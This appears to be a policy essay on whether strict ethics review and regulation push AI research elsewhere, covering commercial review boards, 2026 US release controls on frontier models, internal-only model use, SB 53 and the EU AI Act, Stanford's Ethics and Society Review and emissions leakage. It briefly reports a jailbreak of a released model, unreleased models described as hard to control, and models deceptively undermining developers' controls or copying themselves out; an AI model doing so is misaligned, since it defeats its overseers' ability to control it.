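A company that sells access to its models can set rules for their use, monitor accounts and close those that break the rules. These controls cover people whom no ethics board oversees, but they check for misuse rather than review research. They also depend partly on what users disclose, and the Zurich team lied to its model about consent. A person who runs an open-weight model at home avoids this monitoring, although the model's license may forbid some uses.

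Conferences can ask researchers about ethics when they want to publish. In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) examined how often authors answered. They found accepted NeurIPS papers that had collected new data from crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, and checked whether each paper mentioned an IRB or similar review and disclosed what the workers earned.

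| Year | NeurIPS papers using crowdworkers | Mentioned ethics review | Disclosed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 | 0% | 4% |
| 2019 | 37 | 0% | 11% |
| 2020 | 34 | 18% | 12% |
| 2021 | 48 | 19% | 54% |

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring a statement about a paper's effects on society, and mentions of ethics review rose from none to 18%. In 2021 it replaced the statement with a checklist that asked about IRB approval and pay. Disclosure of pay jumped, but mentions of ethics review barely changed. Researchers who never sought approval have none to report, but they can still look up what they paid. Some of these studies may not have needed approval, but Hawkins and Mittelstadt found that psychology papers using crowdworkers disclosed ethics review far more often.

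None of the 41 ICLR papers from 2018 and 2019 that involved crowdworkers mentioned ethics review. In 2021, the conference introduced a code of ethics with instructions for authors to assess and report whether their work needed approval, but such disclosures remained rare.

There appears to be no comparable count for more recent papers. NeurIPS still uses a checklist, and authors in 2026 were still deciding for themselves that the IRB question did not apply to them. Some newer proposals concern whether others can check a result rather than whether the research was ethical. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring authors to release their tests when they claim that a powerful model is safe. If the tests are too dangerous to publish, a confidential panel would examine them instead.

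Their proposal would also cover a small model if the researcher tested it for dangerous abilities, such as hacking without human help or copying itself. The proposal could apply to someone testing an open-weight model at home. But the check would come after the experiment, and only if the person wanted to publish at NeurIPS. Anyone can post results on a website without answering a checklist.

### Review for a fee

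A researcher without a university can pay a company, called a commercial institutional review board (IRB), to review a study. These boards must follow the same federal rules as university ones, and drug companies use them heavily. According to Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, the federal audit office (GAO) found that commercial IRBs reviewed 48% of the studies it counted in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. Two companies, Advarra and WCG, now review nearly all the US drug trials that go to for-profit boards.

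GAO worried that an emphasis on speed and profit could leave commercial boards owned by private equity investors "less focused on potential harms of research to human subjects". A board that refuses too many studies may lose customers. University boards have conflicts of interest too, since their institutions benefit from research grants. The government inspects few of the roughly 2,300 IRBs in the United States, so it has little evidence on whether commercial or university boards protect participants better. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that campaigns for stronger oversight, points out that inspections mostly check procedures, and that a board could pass while approving unreasonably risky studies.

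Even a flawed commercial review board would probably have questioned Halford's plan to give injections in a house. An independent AI researcher who wants to study how chatbots affect people may find such a board the easiest way to get an outside opinion, if they can afford the fee.

### People who left and people who never had access

Halford chose to avoid review, but most independent AI researchers probably did not, because universities review very little AI research. Many may never have had a university post, or may have left one for other reasons. In climate research, there is likewise no sign that Luke Iseman of Make Sunsets left a university to escape its review.

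Some researchers outside institutions may want review, since Bo and colleagues found that lacking it makes human studies harder at companies and non-profits. Inexpensive, voluntary review would help these researchers, but it would not have stopped Halford, who knew the rules and hid to avoid them.

An IRB would be little help to someone who has found a way to remove a model's safeguards and wants advice on whether to publish it, because the work involves no human subjects. The confidential panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would fit this case better, but it would check evidence for safety claims, not decide whether a method is too dangerous to release.

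## AI companies: release rules, internal use and choice of country

Governments know which few companies build frontier models, and can regulate them far more easily than they could have regulated William Halford. In June 2026 the US government began to influence when the companies released their strongest models, and to whom.

A company can use a new model internally before releasing it, for instance to write code or run experiments, and release rules may do little to limit this. If release becomes slow or uncertain, a company could use more of its models only internally, or move its work to a country with looser rules. So far there is more reason to worry about internal use than about companies leaving.

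### Government access before release

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at hacking and gave only selected users access to it. Anthropic later publicly released Fable, which had the same underlying abilities but more safeguards.

The White House responded on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for such models. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could help officials choose those partners. The order did not authorize any mandatory license or approval for developing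 or releasing a model.

The 30-day period ends at a planned release, so a company that plans no release has no deadline for offering access. A developer may ask the government to assess a model still under development, but the order does not require the developer to do so. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that is dangerous in another way might not qualify.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

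Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer.

The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. It added that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the government published neither the letter nor its reasons, according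 to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

The legal basis was also new. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department treated remote access to a model as an export, although it had concluded in its own advisory opinions that remote access to cloud software was not one. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

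On June 26 the department let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to future frontier models so they could look for weaknesses, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

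OpenAI had meanwhile launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, at the government's request. Twelve days later the administration reportedly approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company can treat such requests as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. The think tank criticizes the administration, but its argument is persuasive. According to Bove, Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily before the government forced the company to do so.

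The delays were short, and neither company kept its model to itself for good. But they show that a release rule can keep a model from the public while the company's staff can still use it. No customer could use Fable for 19 days, while the order, as Anthropic described it, still allowed American employees to use both models.

### The debate over internal use only

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that some employees at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and reserve them for internal use. Some people wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. The report drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult, if not impossible,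 to control in internal tests.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed the proposal more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models. It also said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security. Neither company ruled out keeping a future model internal in the responses Mills quoted.

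The employees said their reason was that the models were dangerous, not that release rules were burdensome. A company that held a model back because it was dangerous would be making its own safety decision, and the rules would not have displaced anything. The timing supports this reading, since Anthropic restricted Mythos about two months before the executive order.

Release rules could still strengthen the motive to withhold a model, because a company that expects a long dispute over it gives up less by not releasing it. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company was acting for safety or avoiding the rules, since it could cite safety in either case. The people who spoke to Axios may not make the final decision, and some of them feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, which could mean releasing a model too early.

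### How a release rule can hide a model

Suppose a government requires a three-month review before any powerful model goes on sale. The review delays the company's sales revenue, but its researchers can start using the model immediately. If the model helps them build its successor, they may have a much stronger model by the time the review ends. Outsiders can then learn little from the version on sale about what the company is using internally.

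Unreleased models can be valuable to the companies that own them, for example by helping staff write code and do research. A company with such a model would have good reason to keep using it even if it could never sell it.

Keeping a model internal also excludes many of the people who might find its faults. The government reportedly became concerned about Fable when another US company told officials that researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. Outsiders can't find such a problem in a model they can't access. Employees can look for faults too, but they may overlook the same ones as the rest of their company.

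A model that a company uses only internally can still do harm. Thieves could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could act against its developers' wishes. The company may also give it fewer safeguards and more access to company computers than it would give a version for customers. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents.

Delay can still lower risk considerably. By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable and could have tried to misuse it. Far fewer people can misuse a model that stays inside a company. A delay also gives engineers time to improve the safeguards, and operators of hospitals, banks and power grids time to repair their software before attackers get the same tool. The June order relies on that time for repairs when it lets trusted partners have a model first. A company can also switch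 off an internal model, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

Whether internal use is safer than public release therefore depends on the danger. It is clearly safer if the main worry is misuse by strangers. It protects much less against theft or a model that escapes its developers' control, and it could be worse than release if the company used the model more freely because nobody outside was watching. A check at release is better suited to the hacking risks that prompted the June order than to the control problems employees described in November.

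The government's framework may go slightly further than the order. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported in August that a company would have to keep a submitted model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, log access to it in detail, and limit its own employees' use of it. Those rules would restrict internal use only of submitted models, and only during the review. They could encourage a company to submit a model late, after its researchers had used it for months and had a better one.

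Outsiders cannot check how this works, because the administration completed the framework in early August without publishing it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent.

### Which rules reach internal use

California's SB 53 is the clearest example of a law that covers AI companies' internal use of their models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluation group METR, explains that the law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year count as "large". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule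 they arrange, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use.

A developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, whether or not the model is on sale. These incidents include a model deceptively undermining its developer's controls, except in tests designed to provoke such behavior. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. The law protects California-based employees who work on risk if they report serious dangers.

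These duties make internal use more visible to the state, but they aren't equivalent to review by an ethics committee. The company assesses its own risks and sends the state a summary, and it doesn't need permission to start using a model. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company worth about $1 trillion, as Anthropic was in mid-2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is broadly similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report incidents.

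The European Union's code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the safety requirements of its AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the relevant chapter. They must protect their models against outside thieves and disloyal employees, and against a model copying itself out of the company's systems. They must have independent experts evaluate each new frontier model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release.

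It is less clear whether the code covers a model that a company never intends to sell. The AI Act's safety requirements apply to companies whose models are in use in the EU, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company preparing a model for European customers may have to assess it well before release. But a company might argue that a model it only ever uses internally never enters the European market. If regulators accepted that argument, a model the company thought too dangerous to sell could receive less outside scrutiny than the ones it sold.

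Auditors could fill some of this gap. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are due to have minimum standards for technical safety controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

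The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The dated commitments also don't distinguish between released and internal models, so an auditor's access may depend largely on its contract. An auditor with access to internal models could check a company's own risk assessment, which California's quarterly summaries alone do not allow. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a conflict of interest much like that of a commercial IRB.

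### Companies that threatened to leave

Moving to another country would be a more drastic response to regulation than keeping a model internal. There appears to be no documented case of a frontier AI company moving its research, training or staff abroad to escape AI safety rules. A company might move without saying why, but moving a whole laboratory would be hard to hide.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI later opened offices in the EU and signed the code of practice. Altman made the threat while legislators were still negotiating the law, when a threat could help the company most.

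OpenAI made a similar argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill, warning that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody could test the prediction. California passed the milder SB 53 a year later, and both OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

Some companies have responded to European rules by withholding products. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next image-and-text Llama models from the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. Its main concern was data protection law, not the AI Act. Apple postponed AI features for European iPhones the same year and blamed a competition law. Neither decision moved research, because both companies kept developing the technology where they had before.

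Chinese companies provide better evidence that training can move. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers, where they could use advanced Nvidia chips that US export controls kept out of China. The export controls did send training abroad, but the companies were looking for chips rather than a place without safety review, much as American stem cell scientists looked for private money after 2001.

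An American company would gain much less by moving. It can already get the best chips at home, and it would have to find enough electricity abroad and persuade its staff to emigrate. Leaving also might not free it from American control. The Commerce Department's June letter restricted foreign nationals everywhere, so a similar order might hurt a company more if it had moved abroad and hired locally.

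### Training beyond the reach of a national law

A company can benefit from the limits of a national law without relocating. In 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued the London company Stability AI, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's photographs without permission to train Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. British copyright law covers copying in the United Kingdom. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the country.

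Getty still had a narrower argument, about importing the finished model into Britain. Importing an "infringing copy" of a protected work can break British law even if the copying happened abroad. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected this claim. The judge accepted that software could be an infringing copy, but found that Stable Diffusion was not one, because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. Getty won only a limited trademark claim, over early versions of the model that produced images with Getty's watermarks.

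A London-based company could therefore offer a model to British users while a British court had no claim about its training left to decide. The case shows that a developer could have an opportunity to avoid copyright law by training abroad, but there is no sign that Stability did so for that reason. Developers commonly rent computers in other countries to save money or get enough capacity. The training also still faced a legal challenge, since Getty was suing Stability in the United States.

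A safety law that governed only the act of training would have the same weakness. If Britain required approval before anyone trained a powerful model on British soil, a London company could keep its staff at home and rent computers in another country, perhaps from its usual supplier. The EU's AI Act largely avoids this problem because it applies to models on the European market wherever a company trained them. A company can still escape that kind of rule by giving up European customers.

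### Ways around the EU's AI Act

Companies may find it cheaper to change how a law classifies their work than to change where they do it. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, studied what lawyers call "avoision", which means obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They included only methods that were legal, ran against the AI Act's aims and made economic sense for a company. They sorted these by how much of the law a company escapes:

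- **Scope.** The company arranges its work so that the Act does not apply at all. It might keep a system away from the EU market, or add a person who nominally makes the final decision so that the system no longer seems autonomous.
- **Exemptions.** The Act applies in principle, but the company claims an exception, such as those for scientific research and open-source software.
- **Categories.** The company accepts that the Act applies but gets its system, or its own role, into a category with lighter duties.

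Each method has precedents in other fields. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants that had similar qualities but fell outside the rules. Chrysler designed a car in 2001 to count as a light truck, which faced easier environmental rules than a passenger car.

The precedents make the predictions plausible, but Yew and colleagues acknowledged that by mid-2025 there was little documentation of companies avoiding the AI Act, much of which had yet to take effect. Their list is a guide to where regulators should look, but it doesn't measure how often companies avoid the Act.

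The study's cost figures also suggest that few large companies would leave Europe over the Act. It cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. That is a serious burden for a small firm, but a company with many European customers would probably lose far more by abandoning them. The estimates may not apply to frontier models. Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue also give companies a reason to stay within the letter of the law, so seeking a favorable classification is more attractive to them than openly breaking it.

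Reclassifying research would also be harder to detect than relocating it. The same people could continue the same project in the same building, so outsiders would see no change in where the company employed staff or trained models. A regulator would have to examine the work itself to notice that only its description had changed.

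## What the cases show about strict review of university AI research

In most of the cases from medicine, biology, climate science, online platforms and AI, research either did not move or moved for reasons other than review. The last column of the table lists what made the rule apply in each case, such as taking federal money or working for a university.

| Case | What moved | Where to | Main reason | Evidence that review caused it | What triggered the rule |
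|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primate experiments | One scientist's experiments | Britain to Kenya | Britain would not have allowed them | Fairly strong | Place |
| Drug trials | Some trials | Poorer countries, Australia | Lower costs, available patients, speed | Weak | Product, federal money |
| Cervical screening trials | Nothing, as far as anyone has shown | – | The question was about India | Weak | Federal money |
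| Stem cell research | Some projects | Private and state money, other countries | Limits on federal money | Strong for the funding limits, none for review | Federal money |
| Pathogen research | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No measurements | Federal money |
| Harvard's balloon experiment | Nothing (Harvard cancelled it) | – | Public opposition | Weak | Employer |
| Make Sunsets' balloons | Launches | Mexico to the United States | A ban that Mexico had announced | Fairly strong | Place |
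| Platform experiments | Nothing, as far as anyone has shown | – | Companies already ran their own | Weak | Federal money, employer |
| AI researchers | People | Universities to companies | Pay and computing power | Weak | Federal money, employer |
| Halford's vaccine | Injections | Illinois to St Kitts | Avoiding the FDA, lack of money and time | Strong | Product, employer |
| Frontier AI companies | No research, but a few releases came late | – | Government requests and orders | Strong for the short delays, none for departures | Release |

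### Refusals moved more work than paperwork did

The clearest cases of displacement are the primate experiments, Halford's vaccine and Make Sunsets' launches. The people behind them faced a legal barrier or a regulator that seemed certain to refuse, and they had somewhere else to do the same work. Slow or fussy committees led to complaints, delays, dropped projects and some deception, but few documented moves. Reporters and ethicists wrote about the three cases because they were unusual, and projects that scientists quietly give up go unreported, so we can't tell from them how often a ban displaces research.

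The effect on danger also varied. Private funding hardly changed the physical risk of stem cell research, but Halford's trial on St Kitts was far more dangerous than an ordinary trial. AI research falls between these two cases, because a company may protect its models better than a university does, while someone working at home may not protect them at all.

How people can avoid a rule depends largely on what triggers it. If a rule applies because of who funds the research, they can look for another funder, sometimes without leaving their institution. Furman and colleagues concluded from the stem cell case that scientists respond strategically to limits on funding. If a rule applies because of who employs the researchers, they can resign. A rule triggered by the sale of a product covers universities and companies alike, and can even cover trials abroad, but it doesn't apply to people with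 nothing to sell. Journals and conferences can require ethics approval before they publish a paper, but they can only check for it after the experiment is over.

A strict rule for university AI research would probably be enforced through funding or employment, which AI researchers can replace more easily than most scientists can. Companies already recruit them heavily, and much of their work needs no laboratory. A mild rule would probably still push very little research elsewhere, but a rule that often led to projects being refused might push out much more.

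### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is probably the mildest form of AI research review that goes beyond an IRB. It began in 2020 and considers harm to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Researchers must complete it before they can receive certain grants, mainly those from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. AI research that has other funding, or needs none, can go ahead without it.

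Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who designed the review, described its first year in *ESR*. Each applicant writes a statement of at least a page that names the project's main risks. The statement must also explain what principles researchers in the field should follow to reduce those risks, and how the project's design applies them. The designers added this requirement because early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely.

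Stanford HAI first judges the scientific merit of the proposals and sends those it would like to fund to a review panel. At least two panelists read each proposal, one from a field close to the project and one from a different field. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants must reply. The panel and these applicants exchange comments, usually by email, until the panel can make a recommendation. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* says this takes one to two weeks. Stanford HAI makes the final decision.

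In one case, researchers wanted to build a system that would detect stress at work. They recognized that oppressive employers or governments could use it for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific measures, and one of its chairs met the team. The researchers eventually agreed to explain their privacy protections, and why these mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel then recommended the grant. Publishing the protections gives other engineers a safer design to copy, though it can't stop a company from building the same system without them.

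In its first year the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 smaller "seed" grants. It asked all six large teams and ten of the seed teams to respond to its comments, and it eventually supported all 41 proposals. On 26 of the seed proposals, the panelists raised at least one issue that the applicants had not mentioned.

Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, that by November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million in total, from over 250 researchers. The most common risk was bias, which came up in 80% of the projects, while deliberate misuse came up in 61%. One team planned software to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and realized that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel pressed the team for stronger precautions. After consulting government officials, companies and other scientists,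 the researchers decided that existing guidance was inadequate and asked the panel for more help. The panel then began work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

The program is still running. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals due in August 2026, required a one-page ethics statement from every applicant. The institute expected to award about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each and listed the review's recommendations among its selection criteria. The Stanford Daily has reported that the panel received requests for advice on projects outside the grant process, and that its staff had begun to expand the program beyond AI.

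### Would researchers accept something stricter?

After the first round of seed grants, Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers, and 23 of the 35 replied. All 23 said they would submit a project to the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their research. With so few replies, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 37% to 77%. Among those who had not needed to respond to the panel, 37% said they would take part again only if they had to.

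Interviews suggested that the review had a more modest influence. Four of the 16 people interviewed could name specific changes to their research. One of them, who studied well-being in buildings, considered rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Five others said the review had not changed their design. Most of the rest thought it was too early to say.

The researchers' willingness to return is weak evidence about strict review. Everyone in the survey had a project that the institute wanted to fund, and the panel eventually supported all of those projects, whereas a strict board would turn some down. A few participants said they had applied because of the ethics process, so the group may have been friendlier to it than researchers in general. The survey also left out anyone who had avoided the process by applying to another funder, and those people would be the best evidence of displacement.

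In the interviews, participants had many ideas for additions to the process, but nearly all said that time constraints would keep them from taking part if it became more burdensome. They were talking about a voluntary application for a fairly small grant, and most could have skipped it and continued the same project at Stanford with other money. A rule that covered all research at the university would be harder to avoid, so we can't assume that the same people would resign over such a rule.

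The Stanford program is better evidence that universities can review the social effects of AI research quickly, and that many researchers don't object to the idea. The panel also noticed risks that applicants had missed, which suggests that review can make some projects safer, though nobody has measured by how much.

### How much displacement would cancel the benefit

A simple formula shows how safer work at universities and displacement combine. Let the total risk from university AI research before the stricter rule be 1. The other quantities are:

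- *e*, the share by which the rule cuts the risk of work that stays;
- *d*, the share of work that moves to a less reviewed setting because of the rule;
- *q*, the share of work that researchers drop because of the rule;
- *m*, the destination risk, or how dangerous a project is in its new setting compared with its risk before the rule.

The risk after the rule is then:

New risk = (1 − *d* − *q*)(1 − *e*) + *dm*

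The first part is the risk from work that stays, and *dm* is the risk from work that moves. Work that is dropped adds no risk.

The values in the examples below are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for AI research. Suppose review cuts the risk of the work that stays by 40%, a fifth of the work moves, nobody drops a project, and moving makes a project one and a half times as dangerous. If the total risk before review was 1, the work that stays now has a risk of 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, and the work that moves has a risk of 0.2 × 1.5, or 0.30. The total is 0.78, which is 22% lower than before. Risk would have fallen by 40% if no work had moved, so displacement removes almost half the benefit of review.

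To find where the rule starts to do net harm, set *q* to 0. Each unit of work that moves carries a risk of *m* instead of the 1 − *e* it would have carried under review. Displacement therefore adds *d*(*e* + *m* − 1) to the total. The rule does net harm when this is larger than *e*, the cut it would have achieved if everyone had stayed. So it does harm only if:

*d* > *e* ÷ (*e* + *m* − 1)

This condition applies when *m* is above 1. If *m* is 1 or less, displacement can't make things worse than before the rule, although it can still reduce the rule's benefit. The table shows the share of work that would have to move before the rule did net harm.

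| Destination risk (*m*) | Review cuts risk by 20% | Review cuts risk by 40% | Review cuts risk by 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 29% | 44% | 55% |
| 3 | 9% | 17% | 23% |
| 10 | 2% | 4% | 6% |

If review does little for the work that stays, even a small departure can cancel its benefit. A rule that creates a lot of paperwork without making projects safer can therefore do more harm than good even if few people leave. When researchers drop projects altogether, more of the work can leave before the benefit is gone. With a 40% cut and *m* at 1.5, dropping a tenth of the work raises that threshold from 44% to 51%.

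The shares *d* and *q* have to weight projects by their risk. Suppose one project in 20 moves, but those projects carry half of all the risk. Then *d* is 50%, not 5%, and a rule that cuts the risk of the remaining work by 40% does net harm when *m* is 1.5. Something like this could happen, because researchers who expect a refusal have the strongest reason to leave. But a board would also stop some of the riskiest projects, which would raise *q*.

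Stricter review may increase both *e* and *d*. A moderate rule might cut the risk of the remaining work by 40% and drive out 5% of projects. With *m* at 1.5, the new risk would be 0.645. A stricter rule that halved the risk of the remaining work but drove out 20% of projects would leave a risk of 0.70, so the public would be less safe even though the projects still under review would be safer.

In the stem cell case, American output fell 35–40% below the expected level. ITIF (2012), a US think tank on technology policy, cited this figure as evidence that cutting federal funding for a field leads to much less innovation in it. The figure is a poor basis for estimating *d*, however, because it is based on all papers by American scientists, whoever paid for them, and so is a poor guide to how much work changed settings. A project that moved from a federal grant to a private donor and still produced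 papers would not add to the shortfall. The shortfall mostly reflects research that Americans delayed, dropped or lost to foreign competitors.

A funder could collect better figures fairly cheaply by recording the proposals that researchers withdraw or that a board refuses, then asking a few years later what happened to each.

### Universities' share of the risk

Universities do only part of the world's AI research. Suppose, again as an illustration, that they account for 10% of its risk. A rule that cuts the risk of their work by 40% then cuts the total by 4% at most, if nobody drops a project. If a fifth of the work leaves and *m* is 1.5, the total falls by only 2.2%. A much weaker rule that cut the other 90% of the risk by 5% would cut the total by 4.5%.

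The share of risk from AI research that comes from universities is unknown. Universities had about a third of AI researchers in 2019 but build hardly any notable models on their own. Neither fact measures risk. A single published method for removing a model's safeguards could matter more than hundreds of ordinary papers, and it could easily come from a university.

A bad rule also does less damage when it covers little of the research. If a fifth of university work left and became three times as dangerous, the risk from all the work that began at universities would rise by 8%, but total risk would rise by only 0.8%. The main objection to strict review of universities alone is therefore that it would probably achieve little while imposing real burdens.

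### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts a dropped project as only a benefit. This makes sense for a reckless experiment with little scientific value, but a strict board would also stop or discourage useful work. One of Stanford's applicants, for example, was developing a tool to diagnose certain cancers. The panel worried about biased diagnoses and about insurers using the results to deny claims. If such concerns had ended the project, the formula would have counted the harm avoided but not the patients who might have been diagnosed earlier.

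The loss of safety research is a bigger omission. Researchers who try to make a model deceive people, write malicious code or ignore its safeguards may look reckless to a board, but their results help developers fix those problems. Suppose universities hold 10% of the risk and strict review reduces the total by 2.2%, as in the earlier example. If the same rule stopped safety research that would have lowered the risk from everyone else by 3%, the lost reduction would equal 2.7% of the total, and the rule would do net harm. Nobody knows how large this effect would be, but it could make a rule harmful even when very little research moves elsewhere.

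The public may also lose access to results, because researchers publish much less after joining companies. This could do some good as well as harm, since a method that helps people misuse a model is safer unpublished.

### Emissions leakage

Pollution rules can cause a similar problem, which economists call *emissions leakage*. When one state limits the carbon dioxide from its power plants, plants in other states may produce and emit more. Fowlie (2009), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, simulated a limit on emissions from California's electricity supply that exempted out-of-state producers. In the simulation, this limit achieved about a third of the reductions of a rule covering all producers, at more than twice the cost per ton. In an earlier version of the study, Fowlie (2007) estimated that extra emissions from the exempt plants would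 offset 62–65% of the cuts at the regulated ones.

The earlier version also shows when a partial rule would increase total emissions. This can happen only if the exempt producers are considerably dirtier than the regulated ones, just as displacement can do net harm only if *m* is above 1. In Fowlie's model, if only one of two competing companies has to pay for its emissions, that company produces less and its rival makes up half of the lost output. Total emissions therefore rise only if the rival emits more than twice as much per unit.

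The formula for research risk gives the same answer. Fowlie assumed that companies could not change how much they emitted per unit, so *e* is 0. Half the lost output moves and half disappears, so *d* equals *q*. The new risk is then above 1 only if *m* is above 2.

Exempting some producers can even be better than covering everyone, if the exempt ones are much cleaner. Similarly, a rule that moved dangerous AI projects from careless university laboratories to companies with excellent security would reduce risk, even if that wasn't its purpose.

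*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews the evidence from programs that make companies hold permits for their emissions. Across 25 modelling studies, extra emissions elsewhere offset 27% of the cuts on average, although the estimates ranged from slightly below zero to 90%. In the example in which a fifth of university AI work leaves, the equivalent figure is 58%, because risk falls by 0.52 at the universities but rises by 0.30 elsewhere. A rule does net harm when this figure exceeds 100%.

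Studies of companies' actual behavior found less leakage than the models predicted, at least in international trade, where Chen and colleagues found no significant effect overall. The clearest effect was that companies in Europe and China put more of their new investment into places without the rules. In China this happened under regional programs that charged only about $5 a ton on average.

AI research might respond in the same way. Established professors could stay where they are while new laboratories open outside universities and new PhD graduates go straight to companies. An analyst who counted only projects that had moved would then find little displacement, even if the rule was slowly changing where research happened.

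Some evidence suggests that rules can also improve behavior where they do not apply. One study that Chen and colleagues reviewed found that companies covered by emissions programs in Tokyo and neighboring Saitama also cut emissions at sites the rules did not cover. University review might have a similar effect. One medical researcher told Bernstein and colleagues that the Stanford process had sparked a lasting interest in research ethics. If many researchers reacted this way, review could make their later work safer even after they joined a company.

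The comparison with carbon emissions has limits. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and companies can measure it, whereas the danger of an AI project depends on who does it and what they do with the results, and can't be measured with an instrument. One power station's electricity can also replace another's almost perfectly, but a research project may depend on one person's idea. If that person drops it, it may be years before anyone else takes it up. Displacement may therefore be less common in original research than in electricity, and more common in work that many teams could do, such as testing a popular model for weaknesses.

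### Design choices that would change the result

Quick review of ordinary projects would keep *d* low. At Stanford, 25 of the 35 seed proposals in the first round needed no response to the panel. Stanford HAI advised the NSF that adding one or two reviewers to an existing grant panel might take less time than creating a separate process. It also found that a good template helps researchers who have no training in ethics. A fast check that lets everything through would also keep *d* low, but it would leave *e* close to zero, so reviewers should spend the time they save on harmless projects on the dangerous ones.

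Dangerous projects may need more than one review. *Looking before we leap* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2023) summarizes a report on ethics committees by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, and its partners. The report recommends reviewing high-risk projects at several stages, such as data collection and publication. A second review might have caught the changes that the University of Zurich team made to its Reddit study after the university's ethics committee had examined it. But repeated reviews also add to the burden on the researchers most likely to leave. A university could give them more reason to stay by offering benefits such as secure computing or the kind of expert advice that the chemical toxicity team went back to ask for.

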